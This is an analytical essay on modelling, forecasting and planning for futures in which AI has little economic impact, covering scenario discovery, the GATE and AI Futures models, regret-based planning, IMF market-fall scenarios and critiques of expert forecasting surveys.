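The chosen box has a coverage of 75% and a density of 83%. Its limits describe low impact in this model well, but AI still has large effects in 30 of the box's runs, and 50 low-impact runs lie outside it. The analysts can set the box's runs aside and search the rest for a second box, which would describe a different route to low impact.

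Analysts also want few limits, because a box with limits on nine inputs is hard to turn into a readable story. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) points out that analysts therefore have three goals, but PRIM optimizes only density, so they have to balance it against the other two themselves.

### A policy on renewable fuel

Bryant and Lempert studied a proposal that the United States should get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They varied nine inputs over 882 runs of an existing model, and the policy was unacceptably expensive in 89 of them.

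EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the search on the original data. The last box in the series contained 45 runs, all expensive, but it limited six inputs and covered only half of the expensive runs. An earlier box limited four inputs and had 75% coverage and 77% density. One of those four limits, on the cost of producing biofuel, could easily have been due to chance. Without that limit, coverage was 76% and density 72%.

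Together, the three remaining limits describe a scenario in which the policy costs too much when cheap plant material is scarce, its substitute is expensive, and drivers hardly cut back as fuel prices rise. The program restricted these three inputs in all ten repeat searches on resampled data. The program found no acceptable second box, so 21 expensive runs remained without a common explanation.

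Resampling helps because a program that tests many possible cuts will find some patterns that are only noise. A stricter check is to measure coverage and density on fresh runs not used in the search, as *REDS* (2019) does to compare search methods.

### Searching the bottleneck formula

The bottleneck formula is simple enough to search by hand. At σ = 0.5, if nobody changes jobs, output rises by at most 10% when AI's share of the work times the fraction of time it saves on that work is at most 1/11, or about 9%. If the share and the fraction each vary evenly from 0 to 100%, 31% of runs stay within that 10% limit and count as low-impact.

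Limiting AI's share of the work to a fifth gives a box with a density of 81% and a coverage of 53%. Limiting both its share of the work and the time it saves to about 45% gives the same density and coverage. The first box describes AI that does little of the economy's work, and the second describes AI that does a fair amount of it and saves a fair amount of time. Neither box is better on these two measures, but the first is easier to explain because it has only one limit.

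If we set aside the runs in the first box and search again, we find that low impact also occurs when AI saves less than a fifth of the time on the work it does. This second box covers another 40% of the low-impact runs, with a density of 77%. In these runs, AI may do most of the economy's work but only slightly faster than people did, perhaps because people have to check all of it. Together, the two boxes cover 92% of the low-impact runs.

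### GATE

No published study appears to apply scenario discovery to the impact of AI. The examples in Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery* come mainly from climate policy and water management. However, suitable models of AI's impact exist, and their builders have published some results on which inputs matter.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which simulates the world economy, is the model closest to the question. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, which raises output, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximise people's consumption over time.

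Users can make AI's effects smaller or later by raising the compute that full automation requires, capping the efficiency of chips or algorithms, or making it costlier to expand quickly. Changing some other inputs can lower impact at one date and raise it at another. One such input is the gap between the compute at which automation starts to rise and the compute at which AI can do everything. If the latter is held fixed, a narrow gap keeps impact low for longer and then makes it arrive suddenly. A search for low impact in 2030 could therefore select a narrow gap, while a search for low impact in 2040 could select a wide one.

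Low growth is hard to produce in GATE. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that with the default inputs, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. The default elasticity between tasks corresponds to σ of about 0.6, well above the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, but Potlogea and Ho found that even much stricter bottlenecks usually failed to prevent a surge in growth within five years.

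They then added three assumptions that slow growth, all at once: developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors saw a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never moved to other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

The model doesn't match the present, so this isn't strong evidence against low impact. Its planner starts by investing 24% of world output in AI, or about 15% with the first two brakes, while actual spending is almost 1%. The default inputs also give 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely.

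They warn that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks to moderate the model's predictions may be forcing the result they want. This is a serious objection to a forecast. It matters less in scenario discovery, where the analyst is openly looking for inputs that produce a given result, provided that the analyst reports how extreme those inputs had to be.

In his review of GATE, Ryan Greenblatt found it unclear how much many of the modelled factors mattered, such as the compute needed to run AI systems. Scenario discovery would also help with this. If no good box restricts an input, that input probably matters little for the outcome in question.

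### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, built the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to simulate how AI takes over AI research in three stages. AI first automates all of an AI developer's programming, then matches the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself until it is far better than people at almost everything. The group runs the model many times with different inputs. Only some of these inputs are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

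In some runs, progress stalls in the final stage until more compute is available, because new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. These runs are hardly low-impact scenarios, though, since AI has already made every human AI researcher obsolete.

The slow first stages are more relevant. Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, used his own input values and got a median date of late 2030 for fully automated programming, with a 10% chance that it would come after 2062. After adjusting for possible errors in the model and for shortages of data, he moved these dates to mid-2032 and 2085.

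The first stage is very sensitive to the input that sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less progress than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this input alone could move automated programming from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since relied mainly on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, which makes this input less important.

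Kwa, who wrote the METR note, thought the time horizon too poorly defined to settle the matter. He replaced the model's 33 inputs with eight. In his version, algorithmic efficiency S improves at the rate

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so the same staff get more done. The share f itself rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100%. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and a higher β means that further improvements get harder more quickly.

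The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa then varied one input at a time and found that two of them delayed this date the most:

| Input | Kwa's range | Effect on the median date |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in efficiency needed to go from 50% to 73% automation | about 4.5x to 67x | reaches 2036 only above 37x |
| β | 0.3 to 1 | 2034 at β = 0.9 |

He concluded that 99% automation would come after 2036 only if both inputs were high. Varying one input at a time cannot establish this, because the claim is about a combination of inputs. Scenario discovery would be a good way to test it.

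The runs would have to include enough of these combinations. Kwa drew his inputs from triangular distributions, which make extreme values rare. If those distributions are symmetric, only about 4 runs in 1,000 combine a required gain above 37x with a β above 0.9. Spreading the runs evenly over the same ranges (on a logarithmic scale for the required gain) raises this to about 32 in 1,000, which makes the search easier. But the share of low-impact runs is then not a probability, because the analyst has deliberately included more unusual combinations than they expect to see.

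Neither Kwa's model nor the AI Futures Model includes the wider economy. An analyst could search them for runs in which humans do most AI research until 2036, but would need a second model to estimate AI's effect on economic output. Output could also grow slowly in runs where AI research is fully automated, if bottlenecks elsewhere are strong enough.

### What the search cannot find

A search can only find causes that the model contains. In GATE, enough compute always makes AI able to do every task, though investors in the model may wrongly doubt this. The model therefore never produces a permanent plateau, and a search for low impact would find only delays. GATE also omits data shortages and laws that reserve certain jobs for people. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* adds that the model lets AI without a body replace human labour in every task, when in practice it would often need robots. But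 some omissions make growth too low. For example, AI in GATE does not speed up research in other fields.

The other two models have similar gaps. Kwa fixed the growth of compute and human labour in advance, so his results cannot include an investment crash. He believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it, but those exceptions are two of the main cases a writer of low-impact scenarios wants to examine. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which rules out a government slowdown.

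An analyst can add a missing cause, for example a yes-or-no input for a law that requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis. PRIM can handle such inputs, but the analyst has to decide how much the law slows hospitals down. If the analyst assumes a large effect, the law will appear important in the search results.

The ranges also partly determine the answer. In the bottleneck formula, the time saved can vary from 0 to 100% while the analyst changes only the largest share of the work that AI might take over:

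| Largest share of work allowed | Low-impact runs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 31% |
| 50% | 49% |
| 20% | 81% |

Someone who took for granted that AI could never do more than a fifth of the economy's work would find low impact in four runs out of five. The search would not show that this assumption caused the result, because every run would already satisfy it and PRIM would have nothing to trim. So it makes sense to repeat the search with much wider ranges and see whether new limits appear.

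Measurements can narrow the ranges more safely than intuition. An analyst could discard every run that conflicts with what has already happened, such as those in which the world spent 15% of its output on AI in 2025. *GATE* similarly suggests setting the inputs to match current spending on compute. Discarding runs this way might eliminate most of GATE's, since the optimal investment in the model is always far higher than what real investors spend. The analyst would then have to cap investment at realistic levels before searching for low impact.

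## Using low-impact scenarios in planning

Suppose a benefits agency employs 10,000 people to process claims and has to decide in 2027 how many it will need in 2032. It could sign a ten-year contract for AI systems and close most of its offices. It could renew its leases and keep hiring, betting that AI will fall short. Or it could move one type of claim to AI, keep its experienced staff for the rest, and decide again in 2029.

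The agency's planners test these plans by working out how each would perform if AI had large effects and if it had small ones. They use the same measures in both cases, such as cost per claim, waiting time and the share of wrong decisions.

### A regret table

The planners then score each outcome, with zero meaning the agency does as well as it does today. The scores here are invented.

| Plan | AI has a large impact | AI has a small impact |
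|---|---|---|
| Full bet on AI | 10 | −6 |
| Bet against AI | −4 | 3 |
| Staged plan | 6 | 1 |

Regret is the gap between a plan's score and the best score available in the same scenario. If AI has a large impact, the best score is 10, so the regret from betting against AI is 10 − (−4) = 14. If AI has a small impact, the best score is 3, so the regret from the full bet is 3 − (−6) = 9.

| Plan | Regret if impact is large | Regret if impact is small | Largest regret |
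|---|---|---|---|
| Full bet on AI | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Bet against AI | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Staged plan | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The staged plan is not the best choice in either scenario, but its largest regret is much smaller than the others'. Planners who want to limit their largest regret can choose it without estimating any probabilities.

Planners who are willing to use a probability can compare expected payoffs instead. If p is the chance of a large impact, these are

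full bet: 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6

bet against: −4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 7p

staged plan: 6p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 5p

The staged plan does better than the bet against AI when 1 + 5p > 3 − 7p, which means p is above 1/6 (about 17%). It does better than the full bet when 1 + 5p > 16p − 6, which means p is below 7/11 (about 64%). Two managers who put the chance of a large impact at 20% and 60% should therefore choose the same plan, even though they disagree a great deal about AI. A manager who is 90% sure of a large impact should prefer the full bet.

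A weakness of the regret rule is that its choice between two plans can depend on which other plans are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a reckless plan that scores 20 if AI has a large impact and −30 if it does not. The staged plan's largest regret rises to 14 and the full bet's to 10, so the rule now selects the full bet, although neither plan has changed. The range from 17% to 64% stays the same. It makes sense to calculate both the regrets and the range, and to leave out plans that nobody would seriously adopt.

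Staging also has costs, since the agency must run two systems side by side and may have to retrain people twice. If the planners had overlooked costs of more than about 2.7 points in each scenario, the staged plan would no longer have the best expected payoff at any probability.

### Hedges and staged commitments

A hedging action gives up something now to reduce the loss if a load-bearing assumption turns out to be false. The agency could, for example, pay its supplier for the right to leave the ten-year contract after three years. Suppose this lowers the full bet's score from 10 to 9 if AI has a large impact, and raises it from −6 to −2 if AI has a small one. The bet's largest regret falls from 9 to 5. The hedged bet has the best expected payoff when the chance of a large impact is between 50% and 80%, so the manager who said 60% would switch to it.

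Other hedges preserve something the agency could not quickly replace. It might keep a few hundred people who can process claims without AI, or lease out an office instead of selling it.

In a staged commitment, planners divide a large decision into steps and state in advance what evidence would justify each one. This works only if the later steps can happen quickly enough. If the agency needs two years to buy and install a system, a decision in 2029 has no effect until 2031. A competitor or a foreign government that committed fully in 2027 could have its system running by 2029. The staged plan scores 6 rather than 10 in the large-impact scenario partly because of this delay.

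### What makes a signpost informative

The evidence for each step comes from signposts. A signpost is informative if it is much more likely to appear in one scenario than in another. Suppose the share prices of AI companies would halve in 80% of the futures in which AI reaches a plateau and in 60% of those in which adoption is slow. A crash would then be only weak evidence for a plateau over slow adoption. If scores on new tests would stay flat for 18 months in 90% of the plateau futures and 10% of the slow-adoption ones, a flat period would be strong evidence for a plateau. Forecasters can use such figures to update the probability of each scenario.

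A signpost also has to appear in time. If the agency decides in June 2029 and needs a year to prepare the options, it needs its evidence by mid-2028. Official productivity statistics are a poor signpost because statisticians publish them late and revise them for years.

Planners should write down the threshold, the date and the resulting action before they see any data. Otherwise a manager whose career depends on an AI contract can explain away each bad result as temporary.

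Finally, a signpost is worth tracking only if it could change a decision. The difference between a plateau and slow adoption matters to the agency because it affects how long a contract to sign. If AI has plateaued, a long contract for existing systems is fairly safe because nothing much better is coming. If adoption is slow but AI keeps improving, a long contract could leave the agency with an outdated system just as the barriers to better ones fall.

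### Telling a plateau from slow adoption

Several obvious signposts, including flat productivity, cancelled data centres and falling AI share prices, cannot distinguish the two cases because they would be unsurprising in either. The signposts below should distinguish them better.

| Signpost | If AI has reached a plateau | If adoption is slow | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of the newest models on a secret set of the agency's hardest past claims, measured every six months | Stops rising well short of full marks | Keeps rising | The set may contain some claims with wrong answers |
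| Reasons that teams give for abandoning AI trials | Mostly errors, or tasks beyond the system | Mostly liability, regulations and objections from staff or the public | Managers may blame the technology for their own delays |
| Use of AI for similar work where the barriers are weak, such as in new firms or other countries | Levels off there too | Keeps growing there | These places may differ in other ways |
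| Gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones | Shrinks as followers catch up | Need not shrink | Developers may keep their best models to themselves |

The comparison with places where the barriers are weak is probably the most useful, because it tests the cause directly. If insurers in a country with permissive liability rules let AI settle most claims while British insurers do not, something other than the technology is holding Britain back. The secret test gives results soonest, and developers cannot train their models on claims they have never seen. But a single result showing no improvement could be chance, so the agency might require two in a row and support from at least one other signpost.

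### Three exercises for UK departments

Backcasting is one of three exercises that the Government Office for Science recommends to departments using its scenarios. A team describes the future it wants in 2030 and works backwards to find the steps that lead there, separating what the UK controls from what it can only influence. The team can then use a low-impact scenario to check those steps, even though few teams would choose such a future as their goal. For example, if the desired future depends on hospitals trusting AI by 2028, the team can ask what happens to the later steps if hospitals don't trust it by then.

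In policy stress testing, the team runs a policy through all five scenarios and notes what would help or hinder it, who would gain or lose, and what the department should start, stop or adapt now. The Government Office for Science suggests giving priority to actions that help in more than one scenario. This is sensible, but it can favour actions suited to whichever kind of scenario is most common in the set. AI is stronger in three of the five UK scenarios, so an action that helps only when AI is strong would count three times. Keeping staff who can work without AI might count only once, in Slow Burn, although it could prevent the largest loss.

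The third exercise considers shocks, which may be failed policies, trends that stop or unexpected events. One trend the office gives as an example is that the big technology companies stay at or near the front of AI development. A team interested in low impact could instead suppose that AI suppliers stop cutting their prices, or that a court makes hospitals liable for every mistake an AI system makes.

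The scenarios leave out UK government action so that departments can test their own policies against them. A team therefore has to adjust the scenario for the effects of its policy. In Slow Burn, for instance, legal liability is one of the things holding back adoption, so a ministry that plans to reform liability cannot assume that adoption stays as low as the narrative describes.

### The health department's choice

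The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the UK scenarios for its own planning. It assumed AI would be very capable, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use, govern and benefit from advanced AI. It chose the three scenarios with the most capable AI (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and extended each further into the future to create more extreme conditions.

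The department's team compared how each scenario would affect hospitals, social care, patients, staff and equality. It also interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others about whether the scenarios were believable and complete, and revised the scenarios in response.

There is a good case for leaving out the low-impact scenario. AI was already very capable in 2026, and a team has time to examine only a few futures in depth. The team wanted to study pressure on the health system, and the scenarios with advanced AI create the most. If AI changes little, hospitals can carry on much as they do now, which the department already knows how to plan for.

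The last argument fails if existing plans rely on AI. Suppose the department trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans. Training a radiologist in Britain takes well over ten years, including medical school. If hospitals in 2035 still needed a doctor to check every scan, the department could not make up the shortage until the late 2040s.

In choosing its scenarios, the department also excluded more than its premise required. It kept adoption on its list of uncertainties, yet all three of its scenarios score 4 or 5 out of 5 for adoption. In both scenarios it left out, public attitudes discourage some uses of AI in healthcare. Slow Burn also includes a market correction in which many start-ups collapse, which would matter to a hospital that relied on one of them.

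It therefore seems reasonable to assume high capability but not high adoption. The department could keep its premise and add a fourth scenario in which excellent AI is available but hospitals hardly use it.

The IMF came closer to this in a December 2025 workshop, which Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. About 50 economists and AI experts discussed two futures over five years. In both, AI becomes able to do a wide range of mental and manual work by the early 2030s, and only the speed of adoption differs. In the slower future, regulation, public resistance, poor infrastructure and a lack of skills slow adoption. Participants first considered what would happen if governments did nothing new, and then how governments might respond. But they expected substantial productivity gains in both futures, so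 the workshop did not examine a low-impact scenario either.

The OECD says its scenarios, which include one where AI progress stalls, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI's capabilities and risks. A scenario like this is useful in such an assessment because any danger that remains in it comes from AI that already exists.

### Official scenarios of an AI market fall

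Financial institutions have been more willing to examine scenarios in which AI disappoints, though mainly ones in which it disappoints investors. In one scenario in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2025), US share prices fall modestly, partly because investors lower their valuations of AI companies. Companies' borrowing costs rise for two years, by half a percentage point in advanced economies and China and by a full point in other emerging markets. The IMF combined this with a rise in government borrowing costs and estimated that together they would leave world output 0.6% below the baseline in 2026. Adding higher tariffs, higher inflation expectations and weaker demand for US assets brought the total to 1.2%. These figures do not show how much of the loss comes from AI shares alone.

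The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (January 2026) gave a figure of 0.4% for a moderate fall in AI shares with tighter financial conditions. This lower figure may leave out the rise in government borrowing costs. The IMF added that losses would grow, mainly in the US and Asia, if share prices fell further and AI also raised productivity less than expected. According to The Nation's *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble*, the US stock market was larger relative to the economy than in 2001, so a fall of the same size could cut consumer spending more.

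In October 2026, the IMF examined a scenario in which the AI boom ends in a full bust, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026). In this scenario, AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn far less than investors hoped, so investors lose confidence. Share prices crash, the dollar weakens, investment in the US falls, and Asian countries lose exports. Some of these countries could lose a lot, as South Korea's exports had risen by more than 80% in the year to September 2026.

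| Date of IMF estimate | What goes wrong | Estimated effect on the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Modest fall in US shares, dearer borrowing for companies and governments | Output 0.6% lower in 2026 |
| October 2025 | The same, with tariffs, inflation expectations and weaker demand for US assets | Output 1.2% lower in 2026 |
| January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter financial conditions | Growth 0.4 points lower in 2026 |
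| October 2026 | AI or its profits disappoint, share prices crash | Growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |

The later scenario describes a much larger fall, so the increase from 0.4 to 1.3 points does not mean that the danger had tripled. The IMF also did not say how likely the bust was. If growth in 2028 would otherwise match the 3.4% forecast for 2027, the bust would reduce it to 2.1% at worst, a severe slowdown.

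In October 2026, the Bank of England was still considering a stress test of AI's effects on the financial system, according to *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (Claims Journal, 2026). It had reason to want one, since companies had issued about $450 billion of AI debt that year by the start of the month (Dina, *'Not everybody always wins'*, 2026). In November, the Bank warned that AI financing was increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread.

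### Why a market fall is not a plateau

The price of a share depends on the profits investors expect, when they expect them and the return they want in the meantime. Suppose an AI company will earn $100 billion a year forever, starting next year, and investors want a return of 10% a year. The company is worth $1 trillion. If the same profits start three years later, it is worth about $750 billion. If interest rates also rise and investors want 12%, it is worth about $590 billion, roughly 40% less than the original $1 trillion, even if its technology improved the whole time.

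Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, gave similar causes in November 2026, when he warned of instability if markets overvalue the returns on AI, profits arrive late or public trust weakens, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*. All of these could happen while AI keeps improving. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes repeated swings since July in investors' earnings expectations for AI companies, while the best AI systems kept getting better.

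The dot-com crash was much larger. The Nasdaq share index lost almost 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the number of internet users worldwide more than doubled between 2000 and 2005. An investor who predicted the crash was right about share prices, but a retailer who took it as proof that people would not shop online made an expensive mistake.

A plateau could also happen without a crash. If developers stopped training ever larger models, they would save a lot of money, and customers might keep paying for the systems they already used. Share prices would still fall if investors had bought in expecting rapid growth.

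The bust in the IMF's scenario could come from disappointing technology or disappointing profits, so a planner who borrows the scenario has to decide on the cause. The four possible combinations of technology and profit outcomes have quite different consequences for the benefits agency.

| | Share prices hold up | Share prices crash |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving | Better systems keep arriving, so long contracts are risky | Capable systems become cheap, but the supplier may go bankrupt |
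| AI reaches a plateau | The supplier is stable, and the agency can build around existing systems | The supplier may go bankrupt, and nothing better is coming |

The agency can prepare for a supplier's bankruptcy by choosing an open-weight model or securing the right to run the supplier's model itself. These precautions would not help in a plateau, when the agency would need enough staff to handle the claims that AI still gets wrong.

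## Assigning probabilities and judging forecasts

In the benefits agency example, the staged plan was the best choice only if the chance of a large impact was between about 17% and 64%. The agency's managers therefore need at least a rough probability, which the UK and OECD scenario sets do not include.

Leaving out probabilities suits the purpose of these sets, because a department that saw "10%" printed beside Slow Burn might stop preparing for it. It is also hard to assign a probability to a detailed scenario. Slow Burn includes a market correction in 2028, a recovery by 2030 and office workers who manage several AI agents, and the chance that all of this happens as written is close to zero. A useful probability has to refer to a broader class of outcomes, such as "British productivity growth in 2028–2030 is no more than 0.5 points above its 2021–2025 average".

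But people who have to act still need probabilities, so they make up their own. Someone who sees five scenarios side by side may give each about 20% because there are five. Two ministers can agree that Slow Burn is plausible even if one means 2% and the other 60%. Nobody can check in 2030 whether the scenarios were well judged, because "plausible" is compatible with any outcome.

### Long chains and many routes

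Suppose that AI transforms the economy by 2040 only if ten conditions hold, and that each has a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The chance that all ten hold is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Now suppose that AI could fall short in five ways (a plateau, a ban, a crash, a war or slow adoption), each with a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A forecaster can therefore consider each obstacle unlikely and still give low impact a substantial probability.

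The 41% is the chance of falling short in general. Any one detailed low-impact story is less likely because it requires several conditions to hold together, though the conjunction fallacy makes this easy to forget. The figure also depends on the obstacles being independent, but a war over Taiwan could cause a chip shortage, a crash and new controls all at once. The chance of falling short would be 10% if the five obstacles always occurred together and 50% if no two of them could occur together.

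Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders applied the chain argument to AI in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They defined transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They listed ten conditions and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones held. The last column below illustrates how a reader might revise their figures in late 2026.

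| Condition | 2023 estimate | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 90% |
| AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 70% |
| AI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 60% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 60% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 80% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 70% |
| No derailment by delays that AI causes | 90% | 90% |
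| No derailment by war | 70% | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 7% |

The estimate for the cost condition has probably changed the most. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, AI agents did work that human researchers normally do, for about $22.50 an hour in compute. But they worked on one well-defined problem, and the condition covers nearly all jobs. AI's results in mathematics support a higher probability for the algorithms condition, and the tripling of the world's stock of AI compute in 2025 supports a higher one for chips. There is much less evidence on cheap robots.

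Critics of such arguments often mention what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. The combined probability is very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. The ten estimates have a geometric mean of about 58%, and a mean of 75% would have given 5.6% instead of 0.4%.

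Such errors are likely because people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier conditions have been met. If algorithms could match people at almost everything and learn faster than they do, AI would help to design chips, cut its own costs and build robots. Estimates for the later conditions should account for that help. Some conditions may also be unnecessary, or failing to meet them may only cause delay. A depression in 2029 that set AI back by three years would still leave a decade before 2043.

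Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did state their estimates as conditional, so multiplying them was legitimate. Their list also lets a critic say exactly which figure is wrong. A bigger problem for scenario writers is that the remaining 99.6% of the probability includes worlds where AI does all office work but robots remain expensive, and few people would call those low-impact. The chance of transformative AGI, defined this strictly, and the chance of low impact can therefore both be small.

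### The expert panel's three options

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a large panel for forecasts instead of multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and is due to run monthly surveys for three years. When the institute published the first results, it had recruited 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters, and 1,400 members of the public.

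One early question described three levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Robots can load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. Under moderate progress, AI can do almost all five-day programming jobs, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the experts gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress a 23% chance, which leaves about half for moderate progress.

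Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow option described AI at or near general intelligence, so panellists could not choose a future in which AI hardly improved. Bouchard suspected that this biased their answers upwards, since they might assume the survey's designers considered the slow option the lowest realistic outcome.

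The wording of a question can change forecasts a great deal. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2047 when asked about "tasks" and by 2116 when asked about "occupations". In another survey by the institute, people put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages, but at 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events.

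One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said that the question asked which option would match best, so a panellist who expected stagnation could choose "slow". The author added that more options would have lengthened an already long survey, that other questions allowed for very small effects, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow level. But the author agreed that the institute should have included the words "best matching" when it reported the results.

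Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, added that panellists gave slow progress only 28%, so most evidently did not consider it a high bar. Bouchard answered that people could use any result to dismiss the problem. If 95% had gone to slow progress, defenders could have said that panellists had seen past the wording. Bouchard seems right, because only a second version of the question, with a plateau among the options, could measure the wording's effect.

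Events have since weakened one half of Bouchard's criticism. AI solved well-known open problems in 2026, so the slow option set a low bar for intellectual work, much like the OECD level that AI has overtaken. It may still set a high bar for robots. The other half of the criticism now matters more. If AI stopped improving in 2027, panellists in 2030 might have to call this "moderate progress", because the systems of 2026 already exceed parts of the slow description. The options describe levels of capability, and AI could plateau at any of them.

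None of the options describes low impact either. Panellists had instructions to consider what AI could do, even if laws or habits kept people from using it, so a future with superb AI that hardly anyone uses would count as rapid progress.

### Why a share of votes is not a probability

The institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress. But panellists had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal showed why the two can differ.

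Suppose that a panellist sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so by mistake if it does not. Her average expectation for the vote is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Her best answer is 36% if the institute scores answers by squared error, and 20%, the median outcome, if it uses absolute error. Neither figure equals her 23% probability. With squared error, her best answer is sure to match her probability only if she expects the whole panel to vote "rapid" when progress is rapid and nobody to do so otherwise.

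People with different views can also give the same answer. One panellist may answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. Another may answer 50% because he is sure that progress will be slow but expects half the panel to misjudge it.

Many panellists probably never made this calculation. The question and its descriptions took up three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misunderstood it. The published averages may therefore mix vote forecasts with ordinary probabilities.

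In December 2025 the institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design because a vote gives them something to score in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed, and because they trust the panel's judgement more than any single expert's. They also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this question. titotal accepted that the rest of the report might be sound but recommended asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored.

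### Closer estimates of low impact

Another LEAP question comes closer to measuring impact. It uses a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8, and the Forecasting Research Institute has given the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts surveyed in April and May of that year gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10.

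These answers imply a 30% chance that AI will have less effect than electricity, down from 37% in the first survey. They also imply a 65% chance that AI will have less effect than the Industrial Revolution, and so will not be transformative in the sense used here. The same panel's probability of low impact is therefore 30% or 65%, depending on whether AI is compared with electricity or the Industrial Revolution.

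The wave that closed in June 2026 concerned harm from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a block could contribute to a low-impact future, but delaying one model would not be enough. Experts also expected substantial harm even if AI progresses slowly. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

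### Forecasts of growth

The same institute worked with economists on a survey that separates AI capability from its economic effects. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked them to forecast US growth under each of the three levels of progress. The table shows the economists' average probabilities and their median growth forecasts.

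| AI progress by 2030 | Probability | Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Not assuming any of these | – | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The forecasts are consistent with each other. Weighting the three scenarios' growth rates for 2025–2029 by the scenarios' probabilities gives 2.47%, almost exactly the 2.5% that economists forecast without assuming a scenario.

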